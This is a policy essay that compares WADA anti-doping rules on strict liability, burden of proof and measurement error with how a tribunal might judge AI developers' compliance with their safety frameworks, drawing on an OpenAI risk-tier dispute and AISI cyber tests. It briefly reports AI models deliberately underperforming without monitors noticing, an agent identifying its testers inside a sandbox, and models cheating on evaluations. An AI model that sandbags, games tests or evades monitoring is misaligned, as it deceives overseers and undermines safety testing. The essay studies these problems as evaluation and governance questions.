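Under Article 2.1.1 of WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code*, athletes have a "personal duty" to keep banned substances out of their bodies. If a laboratory finds one in a sample, the athlete has committed a violation, however the substance got there. For most substances, any reported quantity is enough. Even a blameless athlete automatically loses the result from that competition, which protects the rivals who competed without the drug.

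The length of the ban depends on what else comes out at the hearing. For steroids and other drugs that athletes seldom take by accident, the 2027 scale for a first violation is:

| What the hearing establishes | Ban |
|---|---|
| The substance was in the sample, and nothing more | Four years |
| How it got there, and that its use had nothing to do with sporting performance, but not a lack of intent | Three years |
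| How it got there, and that the violation was unintentional | Two years |
| The source is unknown, but scientific evidence rules out intentional use | Possibly two years |
| The athlete had no significant fault | One to two years |
| The athlete had no significant fault, and the substance came from a contaminated source | From a reprimand to two years |
| The athlete had no fault at all | None |

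The anti-doping organization has to prove only what is in the first row, and the athlete has to prove anything that shortens the ban. But for drugs that often have an innocent explanation, such as the stimulants in cold medicines, bans start at two years, and the organization must prove intent to get four. "Intentional" also covers athletes who knew there was a significant risk of breaking the rules and "manifestly disregarded" it.

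Sugiyama's *Rethinking the Burden of Proof for 'Not Intentional' Doping Cases* describes how the Japanese athlete Masaki Toyoda persuaded the Court of Arbitration for Sport that he had not doped intentionally, although he could not show how the substance entered his body. From 2027, a clean testing history, a lack of motive and supportive witnesses will not be enough to prove this without scientific evidence.

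### Jannik Sinner's three months

In March 2024 the Italian tennis player Jannik Sinner twice tested positive for traces of clostebol, an anabolic steroid. He explained that his physiotherapist had treated his own cut finger with a spray containing clostebol and then massaged Sinner with bare hands. An independent tribunal accepted this in August and found that Sinner had no fault or negligence. He still lost his ranking points and prize money from Indian Wells, the tournament where he had given the first sample.

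WADA appealed to CAS and asked for a ban of one to two years. In February 2025, before the hearing, it agreed to a three-month ban. It accepted that Sinner had not intended to cheat, had not known about the clostebol and had gained no advantage from it, but it held him responsible for his team's negligence. WADA similarly writes in a comment on the Code that athletes whose trainer or doctor secretly gives them a banned drug cannot claim to be faultless, because they chose that person. An accidental transfer during a massage is a less obvious case, which may be why the tribunal and WADA disagreed.

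Sinner, by then the world number one, therefore served a ban for something both sides agreed he had neither intended nor known about. This is the usual complaint against strict liability, and the Code does not fully resolve it. Athletes have short careers, and many people will remember the word "doping" but not the explanation.

Other players complained that Sinner's three-month ban was too lenient, and Novak Djokovic said most players suspected favouritism. Under the 2021 Code, as Bird & Bird explain, an athlete with some fault in a contact exposure case faced a ban of 12 to 24 months, so Sinner could get three months only through a settlement. The 2027 Code extends the "contaminated source" rule to contact exposure, and a panel will be able to choose anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban.

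The Code will still allow settlements, however. WADA and the anti-doping organization agree to them at their "sole discretion", and nobody can appeal against the terms. An AI tribunal should not copy this rule. A prosecutor facing a developer with excellent lawyers would be tempted to settle for a light penalty, so a judge should at least have to approve the deal and publish the reasons.

The argument for strict liability in doping cases is that intent would be nearly impossible to prove. A urine test can detect a drug but can't show what the athlete knew. A trace of steroid could have come from a physiotherapist's hands, or it could be what remains of a deliberate dose. The witnesses are often the athlete's employees, and an athlete who dopes has good reason to prepare an innocent explanation.

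A CAS panel made this argument in 1995, in the case of Quigley, an American shooter who had taken a medicine containing ephedrine. It reasoned that if federations had to prove intent, many deliberate dopers would escape punishment, and the legal costs could cripple small federations. But it ruled for Quigley, because the shooting federation's own rules defined doping as the use of a drug with the aim of improving performance. A body that wants strict liability has to write it clearly into its rules.

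### Why a crossing cannot be the offence

Drug tests in sport detect substances that the rules forbid, but tests on an AI model detect dangerous abilities, which safety frameworks do not forbid. If a tribunal punished developers whenever a model crossed a risk threshold, they could avoid punishment by testing badly. Strict liability can therefore apply only to a breach of the framework.

Even then, strict liability suits some promises better than others. A developer can always find out whether it ran a test, published a result or installed a safeguard, but not always what its model can do. Suppose a company promises never to release a model with High cyber capability without strong safeguards. It tests a model thoroughly, concludes that the model is below that level and releases it without those safeguards. Six months later, outsiders with better elicitation methods show that the model was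 High all along. Under strict liability, the company broke its promise on the day of release, even though no test available at the time could have shown that the model was High.

The anti-doping approach would handle this fairly well. The tribunal would record a breach and order the missing safeguards at once, much as an athlete loses a result even when not at fault. It would impose no fine if the developer could show that its testing had been as good as anyone's. A better-drafted rule would require the developer to test to a stated standard and act on the results, so that a company in this position would not be in breach.

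The whereabouts rule in Article 2.4 punishes three missed tests or filing failures within a year. It is a closer parallel than the rule on banned substances, because it concerns procedural duties and applies even to athletes who have never taken a drug. An athlete who shows a lower degree of fault can reduce the two-year ban to as little as one year, unless last-minute changes of location raise a serious suspicion that the athlete was avoiding testers. WADA insists that whereabouts failures are not just "paperwork violations", because they undermine its ability to catch doped athletes. An AI developer that skips a promised test does similar damage, since nobody can then tell whether its model crossed a threshold.

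The whereabouts rule is slightly more lenient than pure strict liability. Under WADA's standard for handling results, a missed test counts only if the athlete was at least negligent, but panels presume negligence and the athlete has to rebut it. The same presumption would work for AI developers, because a company knows why it missed a test and an accuser usually does not. A rule that required several failures would also avoid penalizing a company that once finished some tests a few days late, as Anthropic did.

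### What the statutes say about fault

The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *SB 53* applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The clause does not mention intent, negligence or knowledge, so on its face the law does not require the state to prove fault. Fault could still affect the size of the penalty, which depends on "the severity of the violation".

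The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Lawmakers added this exemption by amendment, according to the California Assembly analysis, so they had considered honest mistakes and chose to excuse them only in statements. A court would probably infer that good faith does not excuse a breach of the framework itself, though a developer could argue that such a serious penalty requires at least negligence.

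This division is sensible. A company that honestly but wrongly reports that it complied can owe a penalty for the breach but not a second one for the report, so it has less reason to keep quiet for fear of being inaccurate.

The EU requires proof of fault only for fines. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reflects the AI Act as it stood on July 27, 2026, allows fines for developers that infringe the rules "intentionally or negligently". The same condition covers refusing documents, ignoring a corrective measure and denying the Commission access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Negligence is fairly easy to prove against a company with a large legal department, because the Commission only has to show that the company should have known it was breaking the rules. The Commission has a separate power to order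 a developer to add safeguards, so it could act to protect the public while still investigating who was to blame.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A dispute in September 2026 shows how much the choice of standard matters. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated for California's law in May, names four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of them, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of releasing three models without assigning any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

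OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the tiers are a restatement, in regulatory language, of an assessment that OpenAI already does and publishes.

The framework commits OpenAI to less than the allegation suggests. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it, so it could hardly have assigned one. But it also writes, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to publish assessment results with each new model, though a system card can satisfy this duty.

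An adjudicator applying strict liability could decide the case from public documents. OpenAI may have broken its framework by never assigning the tiers, or broken the duty to publish by assigning them and keeping them private, and the accuser would not have to find out which. The adjudicator would still have to check whether OpenAI published the same results under other names, and the answer differs by category.

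| Category | What OpenAI published for Astra | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A Critical rating, which corresponds to Tier 3 | A technical breach at most | Probably no breach |
| Weapons of mass destruction | An assessment under the Preparedness Framework | A technical breach at most | Probably no breach |
| Loss of control | Extensive test results, but no tier | Breach | Probably a breach |
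| Harmful manipulation | No tier | No breach, because no tiers exist | No breach |

OpenAI's reply works well for cyberattacks. Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 corresponds to its Critical threshold, so anyone who read that Astra was Critical knew it belonged in Tier 3.

The reply fails for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, with outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but it doesn't give the company's conclusion. Tier 2 covers a model that matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. The framework led readers to expect a judgement on questions such as whether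 Astra's ability to underperform unnoticed in adversarial tests put it in Tier 2.

OpenAI's best remaining argument is that its tiers for loss of control were still largely exploratory, which may have made them impractical. This argument concerns what the promise meant, so OpenAI could raise it even under strict liability. It isn't very convincing, because OpenAI published detailed definitions of those tiers in May, and if it found them unworkable in June, it could have said so and changed the framework. The better ruling is that each release breached either the framework or the duty to publish. That would make three violations, or two if the preview and full release of GPT-5.6 count as one.

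The case would be harder to prove under a fault standard. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI left out the tiers deliberately to hide a risk, so an accuser who had to prove intent would lose. There would be a good argument for negligence, because a careful company would check its first release against a legal document it had published only weeks earlier. OpenAI could answer that it reasonably believed the Preparedness ratings were sufficient. To test that answer, the adjudicator would need internal messages and perhaps legal advice, which companies can usually keep confidential. An anti-doping agency would have much the same problem if it had to prove what an athlete knew.

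OpenAI's excuse weakened once Fortune published the allegation on September 14. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, again arranges its capability assessments under the Preparedness Framework's categories. By then the company must have known that critics thought this insufficient.

The whereabouts rule would produce a milder result, because a tribunal using it would probably count the three releases as one failure. Three failures between June and September would fall well within a year, but the rule is based on the assumption that athletes become more careful after each warning, and nobody seems to have publicly warned OpenAI about the tiers before the third release. If a monitor had checked each system card as it came out, OpenAI would have had the chance to correct the problem in June.

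Fault would still affect the penalty. OpenAI published a great deal of evidence about loss of control. Its framework does not attach specific safeguards to each tier, so the missing tier label did not by itself mean that OpenAI had omitted a promised safeguard. A small fine and an order to publish the tiers would be proportionate.

### Vague promises and missing tests

The main objection to strict liability is that it would punish the most careful developers. A company that promises ten specific tests breaks its promise if it misses any one of them, and a vague promise is almost impossible to break, so lawyers would advise every developer to promise less. A company that ran fewer tests would also discover fewer crossings, and so would owe fewer safeguards.

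Much of the framework that OpenAI wrote for California's law is hedged, which is some evidence for the first part. But in December 2025, before that law took effect, a review by Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that made commitments less specific or less strict without a clear justification. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog The Midas Project, describes a pattern in which commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a model. It blames this on the companies' power to write the standards by which others judge them.

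A fault standard would not stop developers from drafting vaguely, because a company cannot carelessly break a promise that requires nothing definite. It would reassure a developer that feared a penalty for an innocent mistake, but strict liability can do that too if the adjudicator waives the fine when the developer proves it was not at fault. To prevent vague drafting, someone other than the developer has to set minimum promises, just as athletes who face strict liability for doping cannot rewrite the list of banned drugs.

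In sport, an athlete who evades or refuses a test normally faces a four-year ban, the same as one who tests positive for a steroid and can't explain it, so athletes gain nothing by avoiding the test. An AI rulebook could likewise treat a skipped test as seriously as a release without safeguards. This would work only if the rulebook also specified which tests a developer must run.

Supporters of strict liability also point out that honesty can reduce the penalty. The Code has several discounts:

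| What the athlete does | Largest reduction in the ban |
|---|---|
| Confesses before any other evidence exists | One half |
| Accepts the charge and penalty within 20 days | One quarter |
| Helps expose violations by others | Three quarters |
| Provides other valuable information | 15% |

The discount for confessing would matter most for AI, because many breaches are visible only inside the company. But a 50% discount may be too small. Suppose a breach carries a $1 million penalty and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it. Staying silent costs the developer $100,000 on average, while confessing costs $500,000. Confessing becomes cheaper only if the discount exceeds 90%, or if the discount stays at 50% and the penalty for a concealed breach is more than five times the ordinary one. Raising all the fines in proportion would not change these thresholds.

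WADA accepts part of this logic. It wants the reduction for a confession to reflect how likely the athlete was to be caught anyway, but it caps that reduction at half. An AI tribunal would do better to waive nearly the whole fine for a prompt and complete confession and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment. It should still publish the breach and order the company to correct it. Otherwise a developer could release a model without safeguards, confess the next day and keep the commercial advantage.

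### What each adjudicator would do about fault

Strict liability matters little when developers judge themselves, since they impose no penalties on themselves. Their argument from candour favours forgiving honest failures, and a company can act on it by disclosing every breach and explaining how it happened. The weakness is that the company also decides whether its own excuse is reasonable.

Licensed auditors are better suited to applying a strict standard, which does not require proof of fault, because they compare records with promises. Experts in model testing have no special skill in judging executives' motives. The FRONTIER Act's test of substantial compliance would let its yearly auditors overlook trivial lapses without investigating fault.

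California apparently applies strict liability to breaches, while the EU requires negligence for fines. California's rule makes cases easier to prove. The EU's rule is fairer to a developer that made a reasonable mistake, but the Commission may need a long investigation to show that a mistake was unreasonable.

A tribunal on the anti-doping model could combine the advantages of both. It would find a breach without proof of fault and immediately order the developer to run the missing test or add the missing safeguard. The developer would then have to prove anything that might reduce the fine. This burden is harsh on an athlete who has no idea where a trace of steroid came from, but it is easier to justify for a company, which keeps records of its tests and can ask its staff what went wrong.

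## How much proof is enough, and how well a crossing can be measured

Strict liability reduces what an accuser has to prove, but a tribunal still needs a standard of proof. It also needs rules on which test results to trust, because a panel of lawyers cannot repeat a laboratory's work. Article 3 of WADA's World Anti-Doping Code covers both, and much of it would suit AI. Measurement is the harder problem. A laboratory can measure the salbutamol in a urine sample, but nobody can yet measure a model's hacking ability in comparable units.

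### Comfortable satisfaction

An anti-doping organization has to prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel. WADA places this standard above a balance of probability (more likely than not) and below the criminal standard, beyond a reasonable doubt. Most countries use a similar standard for professional misconduct, such as when a medical board decides whether to strike off a doctor. An athlete who has to prove something, such as where a drug came from, usually needs to show only that it is more likely than not.

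WADA does not put a percentage on its standard of proof, "comfortable satisfaction", and it tells panels to consider how serious the allegation is. A panel judging an AI developer would presumably want stronger evidence that the developer had hidden a dangerous test result than that it had published one a week late.

The anti-doping organization can use any reliable evidence, including admissions, documents and credible witnesses, but not lie-detector tests. If an athlete refuses to attend the hearing and answer questions despite reasonable notice, the panel may hold the refusal against them. Both rules would help in AI cases, where the company and its employees hold most of the evidence. Logs and witnesses can usually show whether a developer ran a test it promised, so a panel could be comfortably satisfied on that point without knowing much about the model. Whether a model crossed a threshold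 depends mainly on test results, and WADA has special rules for that kind of evidence.

### How the burden shifts

A hearing panel in a doping case starts by presuming that a testing method is valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has gone through peer review. The panel also presumes that a WADA-accredited laboratory handled and analysed the sample properly. Without these presumptions, a rich athlete could exhaust a small federation by disputing every step of the chemistry.

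Athletes can challenge both presumptions. Anyone who disputes a method must first notify WADA, which may join the case. At CAS, the panel must also appoint a scientific expert to assist the panel if WADA asks for one.

Suppose the Canadian rower instead disputes the laboratory's conduct, after discovering that it left the sample unrefrigerated over a weekend. The rower must show, on a balance of probability, that this departed from WADA's standard for laboratories. They must also show that the lapse "could reasonably have caused" the positive result, which is easier than showing that it did. If the rower succeeds, the burden moves to CCES, Canada's anti-doping agency, which must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the lapse did not cause the result.

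A mistake is not a defence if it could not have affected the result. Outside the laboratory, only a few kinds of mistake can shift the burden of proof to CCES, such as mishandling a sample during collection or failing to tell the athlete when the B sample would be opened. CCES could answer a complaint about the B sample by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and saw nothing irregular.

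An AI tribunal could follow the same steps. Suppose an approved test gives a model 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, but the testers allow only 10 million. An accuser would prove that the testers departed from the approved test and argue that having fewer tokens could reasonably have caused the model's low score. The developer would then have to prove that it didn't, most simply by rerunning the test with all 100 million.

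In sport, the presumptions favour a laboratory that the athlete does not control, whereas an AI developer often runs its own tests. If a panel presumed that those tests were sound, outsiders would have to find flaws in work they had never seen. The presumptions should therefore cover only approved methods used by independent, accredited testers. No organisation yet approves the methods or accredits the testers, so each side would have to prove that its own tests were sound.

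### A limit that allows for error

Even accredited laboratories make small measurement errors, and WADA's rules allow for them when testing for some drugs. Athletes may inhale the asthma medicine salbutamol, but the 2026 Prohibited List limits them to 1,600 micrograms over 24 hours and 600 in any eight hours, according to the German Sport University Cologne. The threshold in urine is 1.00 microgram per millilitre, but a laboratory reports a positive result only if its reading exceeds a higher figure, called the decision limit.

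WADA (2020) explains the calculation in a technical document. A laboratory's standard uncertainty for salbutamol may be no more than 10% of the threshold, or 0.10. WADA multiplies this by 1.645, the number of standard deviations above the average that only 5% of normally distributed measurements exceed. The result is a "guard band", which it adds to the threshold:

Decision limit = 1.00 + (1.645 × 0.10) = 1.1645, rounded up to 1.20

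A newer edition of the document took effect in 2022 and uses the same formula. Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien (2023), in *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances*, explain that a laboratory can be at least 95% confident that a sample above the decision limit is also above the threshold.

The laboratory measures the sample three times and takes the average. If the average is 1.15, it reports a negative result but advises the anti-doping organization to consider the reading when it plans future tests.

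The guard band protects innocent athletes but misses some guilty ones. If a sample contains 1.00 and the standard error is 0.10, the reading will exceed 1.20 only about 2% of the time. But a sample that contains 1.10, which is over the threshold, will read 1.20 or less about five times in six.

Even a reading well above the limit may not settle a case. In September 2017, the British cyclist Chris Froome's urine sample at the Vuelta a España contained 1,429 nanograms of salbutamol per millilitre after a correction for dehydration, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA deny giving Chris Froome a legal loophole by avoiding pharmacokinetic study*. The limit was 1,200. The rules required him to prove, through a controlled study, that a permitted dose had produced the reading.

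Cycling's international federation closed the case without charging him, and WADA (2018) said it would not appeal. WADA accepted that an adequate study was not feasible and that the result was "not inconsistent with" a permitted dose.

That outcome rested on uncertainty about how much salbutamol Froome had inhaled, and did not require anyone to doubt the laboratory's measurement. AI testers face a larger version of this problem, because they can count exactly how many simulated networks a model broke into and still not know how well it would do against a real one.

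### Proof from a pattern

Some doping leaves no drug for a laboratory to find, such as when an athlete transfuses their own stored blood or takes a drug that clears the body before the next test. The Athlete Biological Passport records markers in an athlete's blood or urine over months or years. Experts compare each new result with the athlete's own history and look for changes that doping would explain better than training, illness or altitude. WADA accepts conclusions from this profile as proof that an athlete doped, even without a positive test. If the testers broke the rules in a way that could have produced the suspicious profile, the anti-doping organization must prove that it didn't, as in other cases.

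An adjudicator can also compare a developer's new model with its earlier ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If a company's new model is much better than its predecessor at ordinary programming but scores lower on hacking, an adjudicator would have good reason to ask whether the testers had brought out its full hacking ability.

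But that pattern should not be enough to prove a crossing. An athlete's blood ought to stay fairly stable, while developers intend each model to differ from the last. The company might also have lowered the hacking score on purpose by removing dangerous material from the training data. A suspicious series would justify ordering more tests, whose results could then serve as evidence.

### How much doping the tests miss

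Anti-doping tests seem to miss most doping. The best-known evidence comes from anonymous surveys of 2,167 athletes at two 2011 events, the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games. The psychologist Rolf Ulrich and his colleagues used a method that let athletes admit to doping without exposing themselves. A random event, such as whether a birthday fell in a certain range, determined whether each athlete answered a question about doping or a harmless one. The researchers saw each "yes" but could not tell which question it answered.

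They can still estimate the total. Suppose two thirds of athletes get the doping question, and the rest get a harmless question to which half of people would say yes. If 40% of all athletes say yes, the harmless question accounts for about 17 percentage points. The other 23 come from the two thirds who were asked about doping, so about 35% of that group admitted it.

Ulrich's team estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships had doped in the previous year. Only 0.5% of the official tests there were positive, according to the review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

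A second survey at the same two events gave much lower figures. Athletes at the World Championships answered both surveys, while those at the Pan-Arab Games answered one of the two, chosen at random. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) analysed the second survey. Each athlete read five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true for about half of people, so the average answer would be 2 if nobody had doped. An average of 2.21 would mean that about 21% had.

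| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Ulrich's survey | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Petróczi's survey | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |

Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that the higher estimate is more accurate. Most studies with similar methods have found rates between 0 and 25%. But their own survey also has problems. Its estimate for the World Championships could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%, and they calculate that nearly a third of the athletes there did not follow the instructions. They also belong to WADA's working group on the prevalence of doping, and WADA supported the publication. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) later compared the two methods themselves in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*.

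Even on the lower estimate, about forty athletes at the World Championships had doped for every one who tested positive. At the Pan-Arab Games, about three had doped for every one who tested positive. These ratios exaggerate how often the laboratories failed, because the surveys covered a whole year and an athlete who doped in the winter could be clean by August. Still, a low rate of positive tests is poor evidence that a sport is clean, and a short list of declared crossings is equally poor evidence that AI developers rarely cross their thresholds.

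Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI developers. A tribunal could try Ulrich's method by asking developers' employees whether they had seen their company skip a promised test in the past year. With only a few hundred respondents the margin of error would be wide, but even a rough figure would be useful. The tribunal should commit to a publication date in advance, because the 2011 results did not appear in a journal until 2017, after a long embargo.

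### Thresholds without units

Anti-doping scientists at least agree on what they are measuring, whereas many AI thresholds are defined only in words. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets given only a general goal.

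Two honest testers could agree on every result and still disagree about this definition. One might count successful attacks on a browser and an operating system as "many" systems, while the other might want a dozen, including industrial equipment. More testing would not resolve their disagreement about what "many" means.

Numerical benchmarks don't automatically solve the problem. The security lab Irregular tests models on real software and hardware and sorts its challenges by difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model beat its predecessor at every level that either could solve:

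| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The table is good evidence that Astra is better at hacking than Sol, but it is less useful for deciding where to set a threshold. Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, and Sol's scores rose slightly as the challenges got harder. This may be chance, or the challenges that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models. Either way, if a framework set its threshold at solving half of the medium challenges, Astra would fall well short of it despite solving a larger share of the challenges rated hard.

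A lawyer accusing the developer could also cite the same table's results on the hard challenges, while the developer's lawyer could cite the zero at the Elite level to deny a crossing.

### Why a low score proves little

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. AISI found that raising a test's limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A developer could therefore stay below a numerical threshold by setting a low limit, without falsifying anything.

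The number of attempts also matters. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no success (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and could then have honestly reported that the model was unable to complete the attack.

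A model may also detect that it is being tested. In the same month, AISI put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it, one of the people operating it, and when some of the institute's research had taken place. A model with that information could behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI has found that Astra can deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. In late 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting such underperformance, but no tribunal has yet had to decide whether any of them is reliable enough.

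Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model can score high by finding the answers instead of solving the problem, so testers have to read the record of what it did. Once they have checked it, a success is strong evidence of capability, because a model cannot break into a well-built test network without some ability to break into networks. A failure is weaker evidence, since it could come from a small budget, bad luck, poor prompting or a model that held back.

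An adjudicator should therefore weigh high scores differently from low ones. One verified success can be strong evidence of a crossing, but even a long run of failures is weak evidence unless the testers can show how likely they were to succeed if the model had the ability.

### Proving a crossing or ruling one out

A low score is weak evidence that a model is below the threshold, so it matters a great deal who gets the benefit of the doubt. In a doping case the athlete does, because the guard band, a margin for measurement error, is added above the threshold. Some AI developers do the reverse with safeguards, applying them when they cannot rule out a crossing.

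In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security for the model's weights and extra protection against people seeking help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had reached the threshold that required these safeguards. It said it had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer clearly do so.

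OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026. It could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, so it expanded the testing of its safeguards and security controls to match.

In the salbutamol calculation, this approach moves the guard band below the threshold. With the same measurement and the same error, a laboratory that had to rule out a reading above 1.00 would subtract 0.1645 instead of adding it, and would flag a sample at about 0.84 instead of 1.20.

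Who bears the burden of proof also affects what a developer gains from testing. If an accuser must prove a crossing, poor tests help the developer, because inconclusive results create no new duties. If the developer must rule a crossing out, inconclusive results require more safeguards, so it needs good tests to avoid unnecessary ones. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on developers, since they control most of the testing.

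The rule has to state how much doubt is acceptable, because testers can never be certain that a better prompt wouldn't reveal a dangerous ability. Otherwise, every new model might end up under the strictest safeguards, at great cost. The rule should also apply consistently. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated doubt about hacking ability, but not doubt about long-range autonomy, as a reason for safeguards.

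To have a developer punished, the accuser should still have to prove its case to the standard of comfortable satisfaction. The two standards are compatible. If a framework requires safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out a crossing, the accuser has to prove that the company released the model without the safeguards and without adequate evidence that they were unnecessary. It doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, and it can make much of its case from the company's own documents.

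### One score and several rulings

An invented example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Of 100 new models, 40 have crossed a threshold and 60 have not. A test flags 80% of those that crossed and 20% of those that didn't, so it flags 44 models, of which 32 are real crossings and 12 are false alarms. If an adjudicator knows only that the test flagged a model, the chance that the model crossed is 32 in 44, or 73%.

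The test clears the other 56 models, but eight of them have crossed. A cleared model therefore has a 14% chance of having crossed.

Suppose comfortable satisfaction means 80% certainty, and a developer can rule out a crossing only if the chance of one is 5% or less. Both figures are invented for this example.

| Who has to prove what | Ruling on a flagged model (73%) | Ruling on a cleared model (14%) |
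|---|---|---|
| The accuser must show that a crossing is more likely than not | It crossed | No crossing proved |
| The accuser must prove a crossing to comfortable satisfaction | No crossing proved | No crossing proved |
| The developer must rule out a crossing | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

If a model is flagged, the accuser wins on a balance of probability but loses under comfortable satisfaction. If a model is cleared, the developer wins under both standards when the accuser must prove a crossing, but still has to add safeguards when the developer must rule one out.

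Better testing would change some of these rulings. If improved elicitation raised the share of crossings that the test catches from 80% to 95%, only two of the 50 cleared models (4%) would have crossed, so the developer could release a cleared model without the extra safeguards. The improvement would barely help an accuser, because 12 of the 50 flagged models would still be false alarms and the chance that a flagged model had crossed would rise only to 76%. If the testers also halved the false alarms, that chance would reach 86%, enough to meet the standard of comfortable satisfaction.

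The example assumes that 40 of the 100 models had crossed. If only ten had, a flagged model would have a 31% chance of having crossed, and the accuser would lose even on the balance of probabilities. Nobody knows the real proportion. Both sides in a real case would argue about it, probably with rival experts, and the panel should state the proportion it assumed.

### An outside test of OpenAI's rating

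In December 2026 an outside body supported a developer's judgement that its models had crossed a threshold. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

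| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical for cybersecurity. It had never run the test on a model before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

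Luck is unlikely to explain such consistent results. A model that succeeded three times in four would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The older model's failures also show that the test can distinguish a model that is weaker at hacking from a stronger one.

But all the runs were on one network, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on others. No defenders tried to stop the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs did not test whether OpenAI's safeguards work. Switching them off is still the right way to measure a crossing, because a crossing is about what a model can do.

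The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition better than the first. The models attacked a hardened target without human help and found routes nobody had planned for them, but one simulated network could hardly count as "many" real-world critical systems. A panel could reasonably be comfortably satisfied that GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical if it had both AISI's results and OpenAI's own, and less comfortable if it had only AISI's.

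This was also an easy case for an outside tester, because OpenAI had already declared the crossing. A model that its developer had cleared would be a harder test. AISI published its findings almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so an adjudicator who waited for them could not have stopped a premature release.

### What would settle the argument

People who trust outside rulings on crossings and people who don't disagree largely about whether the tests are good enough. Evidence could settle much of that disagreement. WADA usually sets a laboratory's permitted uncertainty according to how closely laboratories agree in its regular quality checks. AI testers could do the same. Several teams would test the same model separately, under the same rules on computing power and number of attempts, and publish how much their results differed. If AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and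 Irregular reached similar scores on ten different models, a tribunal could calculate a guard band. If their scores were far apart, the sceptics would be right that the tests aren't good enough.

Agreement among testing teams would not be enough, because every team could miss the same hidden ability. A chemist can check a laboratory by adding a known amount of a drug to a sample. The closest equivalent for AI would be to test the teams on a model that researchers have trained to hide an ability they know it has. If nine out of ten teams found the ability, a clean result from one of them on another model would be some evidence that the model had no such hidden ability. A tribunal would need to repeat the exercise as models improved, because a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

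Some of the groundwork for measuring a crossing exists, but it does not yet amount to an approved method with a known error rate. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025 and has developed statistical methods for expressing uncertainty in test results. AISI and CAISI have jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In July 2026 an international network of measurement bodies met in Seoul to work on best practice.

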